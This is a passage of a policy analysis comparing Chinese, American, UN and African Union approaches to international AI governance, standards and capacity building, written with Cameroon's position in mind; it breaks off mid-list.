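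The industry ministry guided the preparation of a separate action plan on AI ethics. It covers ethics throughout an AI system's life, stricter controls for riskier uses, and rules that governments can revise quickly. Countries are to act "in accordance with their own circumstances", so the plan does not bind them. According to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), CGTN reported that the plan also includes more support for developing countries' capacity to govern AI.

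Johanna Costigan, an editor at Stanford University's DigiChina project, thinks such offers carry more weight in countries without leading AI companies than officials in Washington tend to assume. But in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she doubted that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

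### The Chair's Statement

Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* reproduces the host's 15-point statement. In point 14, the host calls for faster work on security, industrial and ethical standards, within a framework that is "consensus-based, scientific, transparent and inclusive". The host also encourages countries to recognise one another's standards, which would lower the cost of cooperation.

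Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's standards or test results. If China and Cameroon had such an agreement for medical devices, a Chinese scanner that had passed its tests in China could be sold in Cameroon without being tested again. Cameroon would save the cost of a laboratory, and its own manufacturers could in theory sell to China on the same terms. But China would gain much more business, because it has far more standards, laboratories and products for others to recognise. Cameroon would also have to trust Chinese testers and their criteria.

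Those criteria can be political. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes an AI safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The benchmark covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and major national policies. In July, the academy launched an international initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026). Countries could share tests for dangerous errors without adopting the political ones, but they would need people who could distinguish between the two.

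Point 13, on capacity building, favours cooperation based on "the real needs of developing countries". Point 12 raises the possibility of international trade rules for AI, which could have a greater effect than anything else in the statement because governments can enforce trade agreements. The introduction lists "unfair distribution of power" among the problems that require urgent action, but none of the 15 points would give developing countries more votes or drafting posts, or help them pay to attend meetings.

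China almost certainly issued the chair's statement on its own authority. Such statements give the chair's account of a meeting and do not need every participant's agreement. China may have shown delegations a draft, as hosts sometimes do, but the text does not list any countries that endorsed it or mention its adoption. It attributes its conclusions to "the Conference", which also included business leaders and scholars, and does not specify who "we" refers to in the numbered points.

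A delegation that disliked mutual recognition therefore could not vote against it, and China cannot fairly claim that Cameroon has accepted point 14. The statement is not binding, but later agreements could reuse its language, as they did with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

### The dependence argument

Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gave Beijing a rare opportunity to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". The stack is the technology behind an AI service, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Once a ministry has trained its staff on one supplier's system and connected its records to it, switching becomes expensive. The supplier can then raise prices, and its government can ask for favours.

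Basu argues that something similar has already happened with hardware. Huawei and other Chinese companies supply critical parts of the AI stacks in several African, Southeast Asian and Latin American countries. Basu thinks this lets Beijing influence how these countries use the technology and which standards apply to it. Governments chose this equipment partly because it was often cheaper and easier to install than Western alternatives. Cameroon is similarly exposed because Chinese companies have built much of its telecommunications network.

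Wong and Fedasiuk extend the argument to models, warning that the rapid spread of cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards, making it easier for Chinese companies to export and more expensive for American ones to compete. This could happen without any vote. If most hospitals in a region used one model, the people writing the next standard would have a practical reason to fit it to that model.

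Their main concern is American competitiveness and security, and they want Washington to join multilateral talks instead of avoiding them. A standard that costs American exporters money might suit a Cameroonian hospital well, but the hospital would still have had no part in choosing it.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead on AI rules would lack traction without impressive models, and that Beijing hopes developing countries will help it set international norms. If that is right, China also needs these governments' support. They could ask for a part in the drafting in return, but only if they were prepared to withhold that support.

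In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the idea that China is using technical help to impose its values a "far-fetched fantasy". He said China would welcome the United States into its training efforts. Xue may be right about China's intentions, but even a well-meaning supplier can become very difficult to replace.

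The evidence is weaker for the claim that countries using Chinese technology go on to adopt Chinese rules. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines belong to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital infrastructure abroad. But according to research that IDSA cites, their governments drew on their own political traditions and on EU and UN norms when they wrote digital rules. In February, the Atlantic Council's DFRLab (2026) counted Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba among the countries visibly aligned with China on AI governance. Ethiopia, Vietnam and Cuba have since signed WAICO's treaty, but Saudi Arabia and Nigeria are not on the published list of signatories.

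Basu also thinks full agreement with Beijing's state-centred vision is unlikely. But he wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed, and the WAICO signings two months later made that judgement out of date.

### What open-weight models change

The best reply to the dependence argument is that China gives away many open-weight models, which users can adapt and keep running without the developer's permission. Azamat Karamatov, who runs Uzbekistan's IT Park, told Feng and Zhang that these models help start-ups and universities build products faster and solve local problems. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July policy dialogue suggested China's capacity building had come more through model releases than through diplomatic commitments.

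On 12 June, five weeks before the conference, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the American developer Anthropic that export controls now covered its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. The government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 altogether. The restriction seems to have lasted only a few weeks, but a business abroad that relied on Fable 5 had no way to keep it running.

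The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, just before the conference opened. A foreign user who had downloaded K3 could keep using it even if Moonshot and the Chinese government objected. But few users in poor countries could run it themselves. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so storing them in memory requires at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Users would also need reliable electricity, cooling and engineers.

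Most customers will therefore pay someone else to run it. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model generates), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Feng and Zhang. A public service that generated a billion tokens a year would pay $15,000 for its output instead of $50,000.

A customer on Moonshot's servers could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's foreign users did. But if the model's licence allows it, other companies can offer the same model, and the customer can switch to one of them without starting again. That gives even a buyer with no computers of its own some bargaining power over the price. A buyer that runs a smaller open-weight model on a single good machine has more independence, but the model is less capable.

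A model with open weights can still reflect its developer's political choices. Basu warns that wherever people use a Chinese company's model, it might censor subjects such as the right to protest. Users can retrain an open model, but not a closed one, to answer differently. However, a small ministry might not notice the problem or have anyone to fix it.

It is also uncertain how long China will keep releasing its best models. Schaefer thinks that the cost of training them gives companies a growing reason to sell access instead, and that stronger models are riskier to release. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Leaders of Chinese AI companies said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting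 Back from WAIC 2026*. The Chair's Statement leaves room for companies to stop releasing models openly, because its point on open source includes respect for "the independent choices of enterprises".

China cannot take back models that people have already downloaded. But AI improves so quickly that a country cut off from new releases would soon have an outdated system. Sharing the models was generous, but it does not guarantee future releases, and a government that plans its health service around them should allow for losing access to newer versions.

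People have taken up the offer in large numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models had nearly one billion downloads, according to South China Morning Post figures that Chatham House cites. But this isn't the number of users, since one developer may download many versions and automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. The total also doesn't show how many downloads were in Africa or how many African hospitals, banks and ministries depend on Qwen.

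### The American offer

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the American alternative at the India AI Impact Summit in February. He told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local and that countries gain real sovereignty by quickly adopting the best technology available while they develop their own companies. He promised that American companies could build AI infrastructure that the buyer would own.

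This leaves governments free to regulate AI at home, which many will like, but it doesn't help those that want a vote on rules affecting their exports or imports. Kratsios also announced an initiative for industry-led standards on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), which shows that the United States is willing to have common rules for AI when companies write them.

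Kratsios said that the United States would work with local technologies, data and languages "rather than imposing global standards". Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt was more candid about the aim. In an International Trade Administration press release on the American AI Exports Program, he hoped that the world's AI infrastructure would run on "American technology, standards, and values". Wong and Fedasiuk have more or less the same fear about Beijing, that this infrastructure will run on Chinese technology, standards and values.

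Under the programme, groups of companies assemble packages covering the whole stack, including hardware, models and security. Packages the government selects may receive official promotion abroad, priority in export licensing and help finding finance, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, the agency reported in *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department announced it had chosen the first 33 packages, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

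The American AI Exports Program's website calls these packages a "menu" for foreign buyers. From 30 November, companies could also submit offers for particular deals, which need to include only the layers the buyer wants. This should suit a country that already has Chinese networks and needs only a model or some chips. In June, before the selection, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the government not to use the programme merely to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Such deals would tend to be with richer buyers.

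Kratsios recognised that developing countries have trouble paying for AI and lack technical staff. He said several American agencies and a new World Bank fund had started AI finance programmes. He also announced a Tech Prosperity Corps, which will send volunteers to help countries that import American systems. One of the agencies, the Export-Import Bank, has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. That capacity covers all the bank's lending and is not set aside for AI.

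The bank exists to finance purchases from American suppliers, and borrowers have to repay it. Similarly, China's own Export-Import Bank usually requires recipients of its cheap loans to use Chinese contractors and buy a large part of the supplies from China. Either kind of loan can pay for a data centre, but it limits the borrower's choice of supplier for as long as the equipment lasts.

The June order badly damaged the American offer. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said it showed that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) also argued that the order undercut the effort to sell American AI abroad. *The Fable Fiasco*, from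 R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, criticised the government for acting late on a Friday without notice or published criteria.

Washington's control over chips is more durable. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining tenth, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A Chinese model used outside China may well run on American chips in an American-owned data centre. In that case, a buyer that switches from Claude to Kimi still depends on American suppliers for computing power. Huawei displayed a large computing system in Shanghai as an alternative, but a ministry that bought it to run a Chinese model would depend on China for both the chips and the model.

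In November, the United States tightened its chip export controls further. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The bureau considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted to China and other restricted buyers. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Chips for an Indonesian company's own AI data centre would therefore need a licence, while those for an American competitor in Jakarta could be exempt. This is hard to reconcile with the ownership that Kratsios promised in New Delhi.

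Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have signed WAICO's treaty, but Singapore and Thailand are not on the list of signatories, so the rule does not look like a punishment for joining.

### Buying from both

According to India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, Washington favours trusted networks and conditional access, while Beijing promotes broad participation and encourages countries to adopt Chinese models, infrastructure and standards. The table compares the two offers from the point of view of a government such as Cameroon's.

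| | China's offer | The American offer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms | Chinese leaders and ministries | American officials and companies |
| Recipient's vote on shared rules | One in WAICO's Council after ratification; none on the action plans or the Chair's Statement | None |
| Who pays | China for MAZU in Djibouti and probably for training; unclear for computing power | Mainly the buyer, sometimes with an American loan |
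| What binds the supplier | Nothing in the plans; any later contract | Any later contract |
| What the supplier's government can cut off | Future models, hosted services, equipment and updates | Closed models, chips, equipment and updates |

Governments can sign both the American and Chinese texts, but few have. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support regulation that favours growth and plan to explore exporting AI technology together. They agreed to the statement's text, whereas the Chair's Statement was attributed to a conference whose delegations had not agreed to it. As of mid-July, Kazakhstan was the only country to have signed both the joint statement and WAICO's treaty, according to a Reuters source cited by bne IntelliNews.

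Buyers can use both Chinese and American suppliers more freely than governments can ally with both countries. Participants in the July policy dialogue said some companies already combine Chinese and American models. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University told Eco-Business that Chinese technology could become more deeply embedded in Southeast Asia, but that the region could also benefit from competition between the two powers. Cameroon has also dealt with both sides, through WAICO's treaty and through talks between its telecoms company, Camtel, and Amazon Web Services.

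With two bidders, Camtel could ask for more than a lower price. It could require that its data stay in a format another supplier can use, that a copy of any open-weight model remain in Cameroon, and that local engineers learn to run the system. It would have to ask before signing, because it will have less bargaining power once the equipment is installed. These terms would also make it easier for Cameroon to object to an international standard, though they wouldn't change the standard themselves. A government that can replace its supplier has less to lose by voting against that supplier's draft.

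## The United Nations dialogue, scientific panel and training network

Cameroon belongs to the United Nations, so it can take part in the UN's work on AI without ratifying a new treaty, applying to a committee or choosing a supplier. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies for that work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners.

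According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and the Dialogue has no regulatory role. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Panel's yearly report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and makes the Dialogue a place to discuss cooperation and share experience. Neither body may address military AI. Governments that wanted binding rules would have to negotiate a treaty, and technical standards stay with ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU.

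### Choosing the 40 experts

Anyone could apply to join the Panel during a five-week call that ended on 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for every place. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, then proposed 40 names. He considered expertise, discipline, gender and region, as well as governments' nominations. He could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same institution, and nobody who worked for the UN. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

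The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026, for three years. Such appointments often need no vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", in line with the US government's rejection of global AI governance. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

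Governments voted on the list as a whole, so none could reject an individual candidate. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

The United States got what it wanted on private companies in the Council of Europe's treaty talks, even though it had no vote. At the United Nations it voted and lost heavily, but the defeat affected it very little because the Panel cannot require anything of an American company. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, since members serve as individuals and do not need their governments' support. China and Germany also have two members each.

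The table sorts the members by nationality. The last column shows how many of the 40 places each region would have if places were divided in proportion to its number of countries.

| UN regional group | Countries | Panel members | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
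| Western European and Others | 29 | 15 | 6 |

The Western group has two and a half times its proportional share. Africa's eight members come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Measured by population instead, Africa has about a fifth of the world's people and a fifth of the places, while Asia falls far short of its share. On either measure, Africans are much better represented here than in SC 42, where they held one of the 42 leading posts.

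However, people do not always work in their country of nationality. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, for example, has spent much of her career at Princeton, and Rita Orji of Nigeria has spent much of hers at Dalhousie University in Canada.

At its first meeting, on 3 March, the Panel elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. One had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Britain had urged the members to settle how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

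### The Panel's first report

The Panel's members wrote their first report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They presented it in Geneva on 6 July. Governments do not approve the Panel's findings, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI Panel can therefore publish faster and more bluntly, but no government has committed itself to its findings.

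The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes a point similar to the complaint that CGTN attributed to Libom Li Likeng. The Panel argues that countries differ in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. Countries that depend on foreign models, cloud services and data may lose "practical control" over AI's "standards, safeguards and local fit". American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of them, so most governments, including those of rich countries, do not control many decisions about safeguards and access.

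Some of the Panel's findings could help a small delegation in other meetings. The Panel reports that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English, and that safeguards may miss local kinds of misuse, such as an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. A national body that votes against an ISO draft must give technical reasons. An expert in Yaoundé could cite this evidence in a comment on a testing standard without paying for a study.

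But the Panel can only assess existing research, and it acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Its eight African members cannot correct that, because they review the same papers as the other members. The Panel also found little evidence on whether existing governance instruments work, so it cannot yet advise a ministry on which to copy. It may publish a separate brief on that subject.

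One of the Panel's figures was already out of date. Citing the UN's trade and development agency, the Panel repeats that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This figure is almost certainly from the 2024 count of seven initiatives. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva, where the Panel presented its report. Even if every absent UN member was among the 118, about 88 of the 118 must have taken part in that discussion, though attendance doesn't show how much influence they had.

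The General Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. The UN secretariat supports it from existing resources, and voluntary contributions cover the rest. The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy. The Panel was created partly for developing countries but depends on a few rich donors to keep working. It has full control of its text, so the donors do not decide its conclusions.

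### The Geneva meeting

The first full Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, next to ITU's annual AI for Good summit. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts 163 delegations. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. On either count, the Dialogue was far larger than the diplomatic meeting in Shanghai ten days later, which drew about 80 countries and organisations.

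Guterres opened the meeting by warning that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". The other opening speakers included Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, and the two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Tammsaar hoped Geneva would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. That was an ambitious hope for a two-day meeting with no agreement to sign. The delegates in San Francisco had negotiated the Charter, a binding treaty, for two months.

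The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in wide consultations before the Dialogue. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. ITU did not separate rich governments from poor ones, but the ranking fits what developing countries had been asking for. In February, China had urged the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

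Participants in Geneva mostly called for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, so that developing countries could develop, shape and govern AI as well as use it. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation that belongs to developing countries, wanted governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress. These are sensible priorities for countries that have heard many promises, though money for training would not by itself give them a part in drafting anything.

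López had told reporters in April that the process aimed for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The result was a Co-Chairs' Summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
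- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment;
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to the first three areas. The United States had already rejected a large UN role. None of the four areas gives developing countries a part in writing technical standards.

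ITU promised in a press release that developing countries would "shape outcomes — not as observers". They attended as equals, but the General Assembly had asked López and Tammsaar to write the summary themselves, and no government voted on it. In that respect it resembles the Chair's Statement that China issued in Shanghai. The UN summary has a better claim to fairness because all member states had agreed in advance on who would write it, and one of the two authors had to come from a developing country.

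Campaigners were fairly generous about the result. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) described the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time of shrinking international cooperation. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs and recommended changes to the second session.

### New York in May 2027

For the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments negotiate "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance. The text will not be binding, but Cameroon's diplomats will be able to propose wording and argue over other countries' wording, which they could not do with the Geneva summary. The General Assembly has not specified a voting rule for the consultations, and diplomats will probably look for consensus, which favours delegations that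 bring a draft.

The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may decide then whether the two bodies continue, and each country will have an equal vote.

On 16 October, the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis as the 2027 co-chairs. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, also has a citizen on the Panel, the computer scientist Alvitta Ottley.

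### What universal membership is worth, and what it costs

The co-chairs choose the Dialogue's main topics and draft its summary. One of the UN's smallest members will therefore help set the agenda and write the text, the two most influential ways to participate. Smaller groups of countries rarely let an outsider do this. Tanner and colleagues report that France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea throughout its AI discussions. This was more than token consultation, but France chose which countries to invite and did not include Cameroon.

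A UN member needs no invitation and cannot lose its place because another country objects to it. Attendance is also cheaper because Cameroon already has diplomats in Geneva and New York, and the General Assembly has encouraged donors to pay for developing countries' travel. The ministry would still have to tell its diplomats what to ask for.

Developing countries can also win votes easily in the General Assembly, where they have a large majority. The Panel received 117 votes, and opposition from the United States could not stop it. But the Assembly can only make recommendations. The UN's members accept equal votes on AI partly because the results don't bind them, and the United States would probably have done more than protest if the Panel had been able to license AI models.

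The other price is time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | UN members promise a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly agrees on their rules |
| February 2026 | It appoints the Panel |
| July 2026 | The Panel publishes its first report and the Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| May 2027 | Governments are due to have agreed on "common understandings" |

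About 21 months passed between the promise to create the Panel and its first report. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would have grown between 8 and 38 times over those 21 months.

The smaller group of governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 moved faster. They commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, and a team led by Bengio published an interim version the following May. The UN's scientists worked just as quickly once they had met, so the delay came from governments, which spent most of a year agreeing on the rules for two bodies without any power. A binding agreement among 193 countries would take far longer.

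A government left out of the faster groups gains little from their speed, because it only receives the finished text sooner. But if the large AI powers settle the important questions elsewhere before the UN's members agree on their priorities, Cameroon's equal say at the UN will have little effect.

### The training network

On 5 July, the day before the Dialogue, a group of research and training institutions launched a UN-backed network at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in Geneva. Its official name is almost certainly the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, one of the network's founders, uses that name in its launch notice, *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026), as does the Shanghai Municipal Government in *UN-promoted global AI network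 established in Geneva* (2026).

The network is just as often called by the shorter name "Global AI Capacity Development Network", and the Hunan Provincial Government's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026) uses both names. The shorter name goes back to 2024, when the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed an "AI Capacity Development Network" along with the panel, the dialogue and a fund. The network's abbreviation, AICDN, comes from that earlier name, so it doesn't match the official one.

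The Center counts nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries. Institutions from twelve countries signed the cooperation framework at the launch: Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Vietnam. The African Union signed too. No Cameroonian institution signed, though one could presumably take part through the African Union's programmes.

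Much of the drafting took place in Shanghai. The Center, which is based at Fudan University, developed the network with partners in Senegal, India and elsewhere. It says it led the planning for an interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules, and that it made proposals on the charter, the cooperation framework and the priority projects to build Chinese experience into the network's design. The Center has an obvious reason to stress its own role, and the Indian and Senegalese partners might describe theirs differently. If its account is roughly right, a Chinese university did more than any UN office to decide how a "UN-backed" network would run.

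The network's main tool is a "contribution list", also called an offer sheet. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who directs the Africa Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence in Kenya, explained it at the Shanghai forum on 17 July. Each member lists what it can provide, such as a course, a dataset or time on its computers, and the network matches these offers with needs. The other members can see the list, so a university in Dakar can find out what is available without knowing the right person in Shanghai or Berlin.

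A list like this is based on what members are willing to offer. If nobody offers training in commenting on draft standards, a member that needs it will have to ask, and no published document obliges anyone to respond. WAICO's treaty also includes matching members' needs with what other members can supply, so the two organisations may run similar lists with many of the same Chinese contributors.

According to Wafula, Kenya was one of the first places to use the contribution list, with an emphasis on sharing data. The network was twelve days old when he spoke, so there is little else to report. Khaled Ghedira described an African group of about 40 institutions that had already trained teachers from 11 countries and planned workshops. Most of that work must have begun before the launch. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reported that Chuor Porchourng, of the Cambodia Academy of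 Digital Technology, was more cautious and listed shortages of infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of producing good local material quickly.

The network has no published budget. The contribution list suggests that members will mostly support the network in kind, each covering the cost of what it offers. This lets the network start without waiting for donors, but the members with the most to offer will have the most influence over what it teaches.

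### A $3 billion target without a fund

The High-level Advisory Body also wanted a global fund for AI. Governments did not agree to create one in the Global Digital Compact, but asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's commitments. He delivered the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) in July 2025, and the UN marked the task completed. The aim was to bring every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", a phrase that Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* quotes.

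"Our target is $3 billion," Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, as UN News (2026) reported. The comparison is true only for companies with revenue above $300 billion. Divided equally among about 130 developing countries, the money would come to $23 million each. That would buy some 770 advanced AI chips at roughly $30,000 apiece, with nothing left for electricity or engineers. The money would go much further if countries shared computers or spent it on training.

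The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the Shanghai forum that worldwide AI-related investment was approaching a trillion dollars this year. The fund's target is about 0.3 per cent of that. In mid-July Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund "soon", according to *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, a report from Nairobi by The Eastleigh Voice. Almost two years after it was proposed, the fund had still not been set up. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so persuading donors will fall largely to his successor.

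### Guterres in Shanghai

At the Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres announced that every country had a seat at the table "for the first time". Eleven days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as UN News (2026) reported. By his own account, the UN's Dialogue already provided that seat, so the remark was at least as much an argument for the Dialogue as for WAICO.

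His hosts could easily apply his line about the table to WAICO. He had come to Shanghai partly to witness the signing of its treaty, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). In the UN's text of the speech, he praised WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative, then said that partnership was "also" at the centre of the Global Digital Compact. Xinhua's report includes the praise and the line about the table but omits the Compact, so its readers would probably conclude that the table he meant was WAICO.

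Guterres treated WAICO and the UN's process as compatible, and China does too. At the launch of the training network, the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian supported global AI governance within the UN framework. WAICO's treaty commits it to promoting convergence with that process. But neither organisation has authority over the other, and Guterres's approval does not give WAICO official standing at the UN.

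WAICO could influence the UN dialogue during the consultations before the New York session. It will have a permanent secretariat to prepare papers, while most small delegations at the UN have one or two people covering AI alongside several other subjects. If WAICO's members agree on a text by the spring, they could supply much of the "common understandings" before most other governments have drafted anything.

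## Joint positions of developing countries: the African Union, New Delhi and BRICS

African governments could also bring their own text to New York next May. Africa's 54 UN members have 28 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly, and diplomats who want consensus cannot easily ignore a group that large. Agreeing on a position beforehand would also save staff time. If following five of SC 42's projects takes one expert about 150 days a year, six countries that share the reading need about 25 days each, although each national body would still cast its own vote. A joint position works only if the countries want roughly the same thing and can agree on it before the meeting starts.

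### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU), to which Cameroon belongs, has had a joint AI policy since its Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. Officials in the AU Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the drafting, with contributions from the continent's regional economic communities, the African Development Bank, several UN agencies and a working group on AI.

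The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) thanked UNESCO for technical and financial support. The final version, two months later, mentions only technical support. It also recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical effects of AI systems, so UNESCO's help probably influenced the content. But African officials ran the process and African governments approved the result, neither of which is true of the Council of Europe's treaty.

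The eleventh of the strategy's 15 action areas covers "the adoption and implementation of technical standards" to keep AI systems safe and secure. This falls short of what Libom Li Likeng demanded, according to CGTN, because a country can adopt and implement standards that others have written. The strategy also lists a dozen forums where countries negotiate over AI, including the OECD, the G7 and the ITU. The list omits ISO and IEC, so an official who used it to decide where to send people would overlook SC 42.

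The strategy is better on diplomacy. Its drafters blame Africa's weak presence in global talks on the cost of travelling to rich countries, poor information about meetings and a shortage of people who can follow technical discussions. They also mention the brain drain, since African experts are often at the centre of these meetings, presumably for foreign employers. Their remedies are mostly cheap:

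- workshops to agree on common African positions before major global events;
- a website that lists the events relevant to Africa;
- training for diplomats and ministry officials;
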